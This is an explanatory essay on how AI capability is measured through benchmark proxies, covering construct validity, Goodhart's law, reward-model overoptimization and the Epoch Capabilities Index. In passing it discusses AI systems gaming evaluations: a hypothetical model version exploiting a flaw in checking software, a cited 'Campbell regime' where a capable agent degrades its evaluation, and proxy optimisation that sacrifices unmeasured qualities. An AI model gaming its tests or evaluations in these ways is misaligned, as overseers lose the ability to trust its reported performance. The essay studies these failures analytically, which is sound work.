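# Measuring General Capability by Proxy, and How Goodhart's Law Affects the Measures

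## Broad traits, the measures that stand in for them, and Goodhart's law

General capability, adaptability, creativity and resilience are broad traits that people ascribe to AI systems, much as psychologists ascribe intelligence or anxiety to humans. Nobody can observe these traits directly, so researchers infer them from test scores, and developers, investors and governments then act on the scores. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its meaning once people use it as a target.

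Suppose a company gives a language model 500 programming problems, runs automatic checks on each program the model writes, and reports that 80 per cent pass. A journalist writes that the model is good at coding, and an investor takes the article as news that AI in general has become more capable. Both may be right, but the company measured only the pass rate, which is not enough to establish either claim. The journalist's claim also covers long, old and badly documented programs, which the problem set may not include, and the investor's covers law, medicine and planning, which the model was not tested on.

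### From a score to a trait

Psychologists call a trait of this kind a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Saying that someone has the attribute implies that they will, with some probability, behave in a certain way in a given situation. Coding ability is a construct because anyone who ascribes it to a model expects the model to do well on programs it has not seen. General capability is a much broader construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts such constructs with a person's height, which anyone can measure directly.

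The share of programs that pass is a proxy, an observable quantity that people use in place of the construct. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. In the coding example, these would be coding ability, the 500 problems and the pass rate.

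The inference can fail in two ways. The problems may be a poor sample of the phenomenon. Bean and colleagues point out that an exam taken without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on it is a poor guide to performance on problems with larger numbers. The metric may also miss something that matters, as when a program passes every check but nobody can read it.

Construct validity is the extent to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. Benchmark designers often supply little of that evidence. Bean and colleagues worked with 29 experts to review 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and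 only 53 per cent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

### How a test can be reliable and still invalid

Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. If the company ran its 500 problems again and the model solved 398, the test would look reliable. If it solved 310, no one should rely much on the original score of 80 per cent. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put reliability and validity on one continuum. They define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Running the same problems twice uses nearly identical methods, so the company would learn very little about validity from it.

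A score can be highly reliable without being evidence of skill. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an evaluation of benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. In that evaluation, agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of a set of airline booking tasks. An agent that never acts behaves identically on every run, so one would expect the same 38 per cent each time, though the agent has shown no skill at booking flights.

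The same thing happens with tests of people. Campbell and Fiske reprint figures from a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, who measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school both by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. The ratings were reliable, with coefficients between 0.74 and 0.89 (1 would be perfect agreement), but each trait's ratings correlated only 0.10 to 0.16 with its word-association score.

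The low reliability of the word-association test, between 0.28 and 0.42, explains part of the disagreement. In the standard theory of test scores, the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For courtesy, that limit is √(0.82 × 0.28), or about 0.48. The observed correlation was 0.13, so unreliability leaves much of the disagreement unexplained. The ratings of courtesy also correlated 0.74 with the ratings of honesty, which suggests that classmates were largely recording a general good or bad opinion of each child.

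### Convergent and discriminant evidence

A construct can't be measured directly to check a test's scores, so the evidence for validity has to come from a pattern of correlations. Cronbach and Meehl describe an imaginary test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. We can use this correlation to predict sweating without knowing what X measures. But it isn't enough to show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail.

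Further results support reading X as a test of anxiety rather than ambition. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. This is convergent evidence, meaning agreement with other measures that ought to reflect the same construct. X also shows negligible correlations with social class, vocational aim and value orientation. This is discriminant evidence, meaning the absence of strong agreement with measures of other things, and it rules out the ambition reading because an ambition test should have correlated with them.

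A test can fail on discriminant evidence alone. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a social intelligence test that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Its sense of humour subtest correlated 0.31 with its subtest on recognising other people's mental states, but 0.48 with a comprehension subtest from an ordinary mental alertness test. The results did not support social intelligence as a separate dimension.

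For the coding benchmark, convergent evidence would be a similar ranking of models on other programming tests, preferably in a different format, or by engineers who had used the models. Discriminant evidence would be a weaker correlation with an unrelated test, such as a history quiz. If the pass rate correlated as strongly with the quiz as with other programming tests, that would count against the journalist's claim about coding but support the investor's claim about general capability, because a measure of general capability should correlate with nearly everything.

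In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and correlated the rankings of the models. Rankings from benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, were often as strongly correlated as rankings from benchmarks for the same capability. Benchmarks with labels such as "reasoning" therefore may not measure a distinct capability. However, the models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and such a wide spread in overall strength would raise most correlations whatever the tests measured. Even if there is a general factor, a single statistical dimension behind many scores, it may not reflect a single ability.

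Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, because those with the same label often agreed only weakly. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with a shared design, such as the same scoring format, sometimes produced more similar rankings than benchmarks for the same concept, much as classmates' ratings of different traits agreed with one another.

Cronbach and Meehl had already noted a limit of such correlations. When two tests that should agree do not, the problem may be in either test or in the idea of the construct, and the correlation cannot show which. For example, two reasoning benchmarks may disagree because one is bad or because their designers meant different things by "reasoning".

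### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

All this evidence describes how scores relate to each other when they are collected. Goodhart's law concerns what happens to such relationships afterwards. It comes from monetary policy. In 1970 Goodhart and Andrew Crockett studied whether the quantity of money in the British economy predicted movements in output and prices, and, as *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts, the relationship looked quite stable at first. British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy".

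Central banks in several countries were meanwhile adopting monetary targets. Each picked the monetary aggregate (the definition of "money") that had so far moved most steadily with national income, hoping to control inflation through it. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart's retrospective, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), grants that the oil shock and the other disturbances of 1973–74 would have done some damage anyway. But Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. Luck cannot easily explain this, because on luck alone an aggregate picked for its good record should tend to fall back towards the others, but not below them.

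At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart summed this up in the remark that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure "for control purposes". He describes the remark as a throwaway joke based on limited observation, but he also gives a mechanism, which the Lucas critique in economics shares. When an authority changes how it controls people, they change their behaviour, so the old statistics no longer describe what they do. He adds that authorities like to be able to claim success, and may ignore it when someone manipulates the figures.

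Donald Campbell, Fiske's co-author, reached a parallel conclusion from American social programmes, and versions of it date back to about 1969. He stated it as two laws: the more heavily people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the social process it is meant to monitor.

Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a department solves, illustrate how pressure to improve a measure can distort both the measure and the process it tracks. Departments under pressure to raise the rate could inflate it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the crime. In plea bargaining, a burglar could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, according to the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, some that the burglar had not committed. This distorts justice as well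 as the rate. Campbell admitted that most of the evidence was anecdotal.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on the audit of British universities.

The three statements are about different things. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities. For example, a central bank may still count the money supply accurately after the count has stopped indicating anything about inflation. Campbell's covers both falsified counts and damage to the activity being counted, each as a matter of degree. Strathern's is an unqualified rule about measures and targets, which omits the relationship, the degree and Goodhart's "tend to".

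In the coding benchmark example, Goodhart's version would mean that the model really does pass 80 per cent of the problems, but its score has become a worse guide to how it handles other programs. Campbell's version would include cases where a company secretly adds the answers to the training data, or neglects useful programming work to improve the score.

*Goodhart as epistemologist*, an essay by Davies, objects to Strathern's wording of the law as a flat rule. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure. The number of smallpox infections likewise remained a good measure for people trying to eradicate the disease. On this reading, Goodhart's point applies to proxies for the hidden states of complex systems, and the remedy is to target the thing one cares about. This is a good objection to Strathern's wording, but the remedy is hard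 to apply to general capability or creativity, because every available target is a proxy.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses the two older names for different situations in AI. In its "Goodhart regime", an AI agent faces a fixed evaluation and moves its effort from what the evaluation leaves out to what it covers, so a broader evaluation helps. In the "Campbell regime", the agent is capable enough to degrade the evaluation itself, possibly faster than anyone can repair it. The paper offers its claims about the Campbell regime as conjectures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the failures more finely, by the mechanism that produces them.

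### Describing, optimising and deciding

How much this matters depends on how people use a score. They may use it to describe systems, to train or select them, or to decide what to allow, and each use needs different evidence.

A measure has to meet the fewest requirements when it is used only for description. A researcher who wants to know which of ten models codes best needs a reliable score that ranks them roughly in order of their actual coding ability. Campbell thought school achievement tests could serve this purpose well under normal teaching aimed at general competence, and objected only to making the scores the goal of the teaching.

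Optimisation pressure is how strongly training, selection or incentives push a proxy upward. A company adds it by training a model on problems like those in the benchmark, or by building twenty versions and keeping the top scorer, even with no change in training. To remain a good proxy, the score must track the construct among the systems this pressure produces, but the earlier correlations came from systems that nobody had built for the test. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) warns that an influential benchmark may end up measuring familiarity with its own structure. Optimising for a test can also improve the ability it measures, as when practice for a driving test makes people better drivers. A held-out test, which measures the same construct but which nobody has optimised for, helps to distinguish the two cases.

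Using a score to decide what to allow requires a threshold, and some people will have a stake in which side of it a system falls. Caban notes that benchmark scores already support deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims of legal compliance, and proposes requiring closer agreement between raters as the stakes rise, with at least 0.67 on a chance-corrected scale for exploratory work and 0.80 when deployment depends on the score.

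However, agreement between raters does not make a test valid if it measures the wrong construct. Desai and colleagues found that the accuracy score on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. Companies often report this score as the only bias result for a new commercial model, so a regulator who relied on it to judge bias might be approving models for their reasoning.

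## How optimisation separates a measure from what it measures

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart failures by mechanism. They begin with a regulator who cannot observe the goal, so the regulator sets a threshold for a proxy and keeps every option whose proxy value passes the threshold.

"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" distinguishes four forms of the law. In the regressional form, selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. In the extremal form, selection reaches extreme cases where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal form, the regulator's intervention breaks that relationship. In the adversarial form, someone with different aims breaks it. The forms often occur together, but the damage they do varies widely.

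### Picking the highest score

Suppose the company with the coding benchmark builds 100 versions of its model and keeps the one with the highest pass rate. Each version's score is P = T + E, where T is the trait (coding ability) and E is everything else that affects the score, such as luck or a knack for these particular problems. We assume that T and E are independent and normally distributed, and we measure each from its average, so both have mean zero.

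The variance of P is then var(T) + var(E), and the covariance of T with P is var(T), because E is unrelated to T. Let b = var(T)/(var(T) + var(E)). The remainder T − bP has zero covariance with P, and for jointly normal quantities zero covariance means independence. The remainder therefore averages zero whatever the score, which gives

E[T given P = p] = p × var(T) / (var(T) + var(E)).

If both variances are 1, the fraction is one half. P has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winning version therefore scores about 3.5 above the mean on average, but its expected ability is about 1.8 above the mean. A company that treated the score as a direct measure of ability would overstate the winner's lead by a factor of two. It would probably also have picked the wrong version,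 since the most able of the 100 has an expected ability of about 2.5.

Selection still helps, because a version picked at random has an expected ability of zero. Testing 1,000 versions instead of 100 would raise the winner's expected ability to about 2.3. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the same formula and an approximate version for small bounded errors. They point out that if this were the only effect, the true quantity would always rise with the proxy.

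*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional form as seemingly the easiest to beat, because anyone who knows the two variances can use Bayes' rule to shrink the scores by the right amount. But shrinking the scores doesn't change their ranking, and the variance of E is hard to estimate. Rerunning the benchmark shows how much scores vary through luck, but not how much they vary because some models are unusually good at these 500 problems in particular.

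The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that all this is just the irreducible error of an imperfect correlation, while the name "Goodhart" suggests that something has gone unexpectedly wrong. The objection seems right for the normal case, where the score overstates how good the winner is, but choosing by score is never worse for the company than choosing at random.

### When errors are occasionally enormous

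The reassuring result depends on the normal distribution. Suppose one version in a thousand writes programs that exploit a flaw in the checking software, and so passes all 500 problems whatever its ability. The other versions behave as before. With 20 versions, the pool probably contains no exploiters, and the top scorer has an expected ability of about 1.3. With 100 versions, this rises to 1.6. With 1,000, it drops to about 0.8, because there is a 63 per cent chance that the pool contains at least one exploiter. With 5,000, the top scorer is almost certainly an exploiter, and its expected ability is close to the average of all the versions.

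The mathematical results concern heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is huge, it is usually because one of them is huge. So if a score is the true value plus an independent error, and the error has the heavier tail, an extreme score is mostly due to extreme error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the correlation between measure and goal changes within the top-scoring fraction as that fraction shrinks. They call the law weak if the correlation goes to zero, so that further optimisation is useless, and strong if it turns negative, so that further optimisation does harm. Their main results assume that the error is independent of the goal:

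| Goal | Error | Effect of selecting ever more strictly on the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The expected goal rises, then levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The expected goal rises, then falls back to its level without selection |

The correlation is negative in the power-law case because a weak candidate needs a larger error than a strong one to clear the threshold. Under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error exceeds it on average. Among the candidates that pass, the weaker ones therefore tend to have higher scores.

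A high overall correlation between a measure and its goal offers little protection when the measure is optimised. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, even with a correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive. Their estimate assumes a bounded goal and a power-law error. When the goal also follows a power law, selection can become much stricter before it does harm.

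Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give conditions under which the expected trait of whatever passes selection returns to the unselected average as the threshold rises, so that unlimited selection achieves nothing. The error must be independent of the trait and subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The trait must have a finite mean and a tail sufficiently lighter than the error's. If the error is independent but its tail is thinner than any exponential, and the trait has no upper limit, the expected trait instead grows without bound.

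Pass rates cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a benchmark scored by pass rate cannot strictly meet the heavy-tail condition. Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded quantity as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

Independence between the error and the trait is the harder assumption to defend. Without it, an error that averages zero and has a light tail at every level of the trait is not enough. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the trait is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when the trait lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from that middle band, so stricter selection never leads to exceptional ability. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the law without assuming independence.

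Dependence between the error and the goal can also make the result far worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has its thickest tail where the goal is worst. Maximising the measure then drives the expected goal to minus infinity. They also simulated a simple recommendation algorithm that shifts its users' tastes, using a measure that underestimated the shift. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the highest measure scored only 986 on the goal, while the best setting scored 56,539. They do not treat this toy model as compelling evidence about real systems.

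### Scores outside the familiar range

The extremal form arises when high scores lie beyond the range in which anyone has checked the relationship between score and capability. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens. A simplified rule may fit the observed range but fail outside it, as when a straight line fitted to models that pass 20 to 60 per cent of the problems is used to judge one that passes 95 per cent. Or the relationship itself may change. Suppose 3 per cent of the problems have faulty checks that reject correct programs. A higher score can reflect better programming up to a pass rate of 97 per cent, but beyond that a model can gain only by writing incorrect programs that the faulty checks accept.

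*Embedded Agency* relates the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The Bayesian correction does not help with the extremal form because it uses variances from the old range.

### Interventions and opponents

Regressional and extremal failures can occur even when someone only chooses among existing models. Causal failures require someone to intervene to raise the score, and Manheim and Garrabrant identify three places where the intervention can go wrong.

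Two measures can correlate because they share a cause. For example, two school tests may correlate partly because both reward skill at taking tests. If a teacher trains that skill, the remaining correlation reflects other factors and is likely to be lower. Similarly, a company might train its models to format answers the way automatic checkers expect. Their scores on many benchmarks would rise, but among models with this training, a score on one benchmark would probably be a worse predictor of scores on the others.

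An intervention can also act on a step between the trait and the score. Skilled programmers make few syntax errors, and programs without syntax errors pass more checks. A tool that repairs syntax before the checks run will raise the pass rate without changing the model's ability. Or an intervention can set the score directly, as when a teacher alters grades. A company comes close to this if it changes the harness (the software around the model during a test) to allow ten attempts at each problem and count the best.

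The adversarial form involves a second party. Suppose a government will buy the coding model with the highest pass rate, and a vendor wants to sell it one that recommends the vendor's own cloud services. The vendor trains many versions and submits only those that make the recommendations and happen to score above their real ability. Recommendations and pass rates may be unrelated across all the versions the vendor trained, but the best scorers the government sees are the ones that recommend the vendor's services. The vendor has exploited existing regressional error without tampering with the benchmark. Outright cheating on benchmarks is a cruder adversarial method.

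Manheim and Garrabrant treat incentives as a separate adversarial case, the cobra effect. The name comes from a story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

### Effort moves to the measured tasks

In economic theory, incentives can misdirect effort even when the agent is honest and the measure is accurate. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers a model that can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. The reason is that most jobs include several tasks, and a bonus for one draws effort away from the rest.

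Suppose a programmer works forty hours a week for a fixed wage and is happy to divide them as the employer asks, half on making programs pass checks and half on documentation. If the employer adds even a small bonus for each passed check, the programmer loses bonus pay for every hour spent on documentation, and one who cares only about pay will spend all forty hours on checks. When documentation matters enough, the employer does better with no bonus, however accurately it can count passed checks.

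The economist George Baker expressed this distortion as the angle between two vectors. One lists how much a unit of effort on each task adds to the employer's value, and the other lists how much it adds to the measure. The measure distorts effort more as the angle widens.

Suppose a worker divides effort between two equally valuable tasks. Efforts a₁ and a₂ produce a value of a₁ + a₂ and cost the worker (a₁² + a₂²)/2. A worker who earns a bonus of b per unit of a₁ alone will choose a₁ = b and a₂ = 0. The value net of cost is then b − b²/2, which is at most 0.5. If the measure covered both tasks equally, the net value could reach 1. The tasks have weights (1, 1) in the value and (1, 0) in the measure. These vectors are 45 degrees apart, and the fraction achieved, one half, is the square of the cosine of that angle.

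A measure can therefore correlate well with value and still be a bad basis for pay. A firm's sales and its long-term value may rise and fall together because market conditions affect both, even if a manager's efforts to raise sales add nothing to long-term value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a related result for a machine that optimises a proxy. A person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but the proxy covers only some of them. The attributes share a constraint, so eventually one can increase only if another decreases. The machine then reduces the omitted attributes to free resources for those the proxy covers.

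Their example is a recommender system with four attributes, whose total utility is the sum of the four and whose constraint is that the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The same arithmetic works for a coding model with the attributes passed checks, speed, readability and security. Let the proxy cover only the first two, and let no attribute fall below zero:

| Stage | Passed checks | Speed | Readability | Security | Proxy | Utility |
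|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout and accurately measures the attributes it covers. Anyone who compared it with utility during the first half would have seen both rise.

The general theorem needs two conditions. First, any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both hold, completely optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, whichever algorithm is used. Without the first condition, this result is not guaranteed.

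### The reward-model experiment

In 2022 Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured such a decline in language models. Developers often train these models against a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. Checking against human preferences throughout would have required a very large number of expensive judgements, so the researchers instead used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, set aside a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

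They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its responses score higher. For both methods, they measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 when n is 100. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward R followed two curves:

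- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Both gold reward curves rise and then fall, while the proxy's own score keeps climbing. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at log d = α/β − 1 for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the gain is back to zero at twice the peak distance. In the reinforcement learning runs, α barely depended on the size of the proxy and β shrank as the proxy grew, so larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold reward fell. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold reward well.

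One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which had a higher gold score than "A sponge". Results for single questions are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

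Gao and colleagues attribute the α part of the shortfall to regressional error, and most of β, which causes the decline, to the extremal form. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length past the point where it helped. Kwa and colleagues reach a compatible view from the mathematics. Independent light-tailed errors should not produce a decline, and the open reward models they sampled mostly appeared to have light tails. They infer that the errors probably depend on quality, so responses that fool the proxy are also bad in other ways, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

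The experiment leaves out the gap between the gold model and real people. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to behave adversarially, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable ones.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It replaced the gold reward with how often GPT-4 preferred the responses. The reinforcement learning curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

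Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but could not identify a clean law for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its model, the quality of possible responses follows independent normal distributions, and the proxy learns from M pairwise comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation does not increase the gain and may reduce it.

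Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gold reward depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and values of M from 600 to 300,000. With noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward. With noisy labels, it explained about 95 or 96 per cent. Under this law, adding data is an inefficient remedy, because doubling the useful amount of optimisation requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. They have not tested the law with human preferences or by training a language model against the proxies.

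### When a proxy survives the pressure

Strong selection can even improve a measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the goal and the measurement error both follow power laws and the error has the thinner tail, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top scorers approaches 1 as selection becomes stricter. This favours tests on which ability varies enormously and luck contributes little, such as factorising a very large number, where a program that succeeds has almost certainly not guessed the answer.

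Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the optimiser does not change the omitted attributes, and the proxy correctly values the attributes it covers, every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. If the optimiser can change the omitted attributes, small steps are still safe as long as it wastes no resources and the proxy covers the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. In the coding example, this holds for passed checks and speed until all four attributes reach 5, which is where utility starts to fall. Revising the proxy at that point would avoid the loss.

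Whether an intervention preserves the link between score and ability depends on how it raises the score. Training that makes the model a better programmer preserves the link, whereas a syntax-repair tool raises the pass rate without improving the model's programming ability. When other parties have a stake in the score, preserving the link also requires that they have no easier way to raise it than improving the trait being measured.

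It is hard to know beforehand whether a given proxy meets these conditions. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point of a general-purpose system's objective in advance, and they therefore call for a limit on optimisation. The reward-model experiments show that researchers can predict the turning point, but only if they have a gold reward to fit the curves to. A company with a coding benchmark has no gold score for ability, and the closest substitute is a held-out test.

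## Combining many benchmarks into one general score

No single benchmark covers everything that people mean by general capability, so researchers combine many benchmarks into one number. Most models have taken only some of the tests, so a simple average favours models that took easy ones. A model whose only score is 90 per cent on school arithmetic would rank above one whose only score is 30 per cent on research mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compiles 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible scores.

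Even when the table is complete, averaging is flawed because it treats all questions as interchangeable, as Federiakin (2025) points out in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*. A correct answer to a hard question should count for more than one to an easy question, and some questions separate strong models from weak ones much better than others do.

### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

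Item response theory estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of test-takers together. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams. Ho and four colleagues applied a version of it to AI models. Three of the five work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated score based on their method, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and more are being added.

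The method predicts each score from one equation:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. If a model has a capability of 2 and a benchmark has a slope of 1.5 and a difficulty of 1, α(C − D) is 1.5 and the expected score is about 82 per cent. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 3, α(C − D) is −1.5 and the expected score falls to about 18 per cent.

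The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to raise its score from 20 to 80 per cent. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability better, but only over a narrow range of capability.

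Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve because they expected scores to rise roughly in line with capability except on tests that are much too easy or much too hard. The curve runs from 0 to 100 per cent, which is an approximation because random guessing scores 25 per cent on questions with four options, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100.

### How overlapping tests connect old and new models

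The method can compare two models that have no test in common, as long as other models connect them. Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test, scoring 50 per cent, and a recent model has taken only a hard test, scoring 75 per cent. A model released between them took both, scoring 90 per cent on the easy test and 25 per cent on the hard one. Assume for now that both tests have a slope of 1.

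Rearranging the equation gives C − D = log(score/(1 − score)), with a natural logarithm. The middle model is therefore 2.2 above the easy test and 1.1 below the hard one, so the hard test is 3.3 harder. The old model is level with the easy test and the recent model is 1.1 above the hard one, which puts the recent model 4.4 ahead of the old one. The equation can also be used to estimate the scores missing from the table. The recent model should score about 99 per cent on the easy test, and the old model about 4 per cent on the hard one.

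This result depends heavily on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 0.5, each distance from it would double, and the recent model would be 6.6 ahead instead of 4.4. One connecting model is not enough to estimate the slopes, because its two scores cannot determine a capability, a difficulty and two slopes. The method needs several models of different capability on each test, and enough tests for each model. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped every model with three or fewer scores.

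In real data the connections also conflict, because a model may do better on one test and worse on another than its capability predicts. Ho and colleagues chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the total squared error across all the scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. They made no assumption about how capability depends on a model's release date or the computing power used to train it.

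### What a score of 150 means

The equation uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predictions. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes would not change them either. The data therefore cannot determine the scale's zero or unit, and someone has to choose them.

Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI instead fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. That is 24 points above GPT-5, slightly more than the 20 points between the two fixed models. The scale's zero is arbitrary,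 so this lead does not mean that the model is 16 per cent more capable than GPT-5.

Epoch AI refits the whole table whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. The score also depends on which benchmarks are in the table. For example, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes a version that Anthropic computes with internal benchmarks added.

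### How precise the index is

In 2026 Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says that one reason for the change was to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. The published ECI is now the mean of the plausible values for a model's capability, with an interval that has a 90 per cent probability of containing that capability if the method's assumptions hold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their values are set by definition. The intervals for all other models describe their positions relative to those two.

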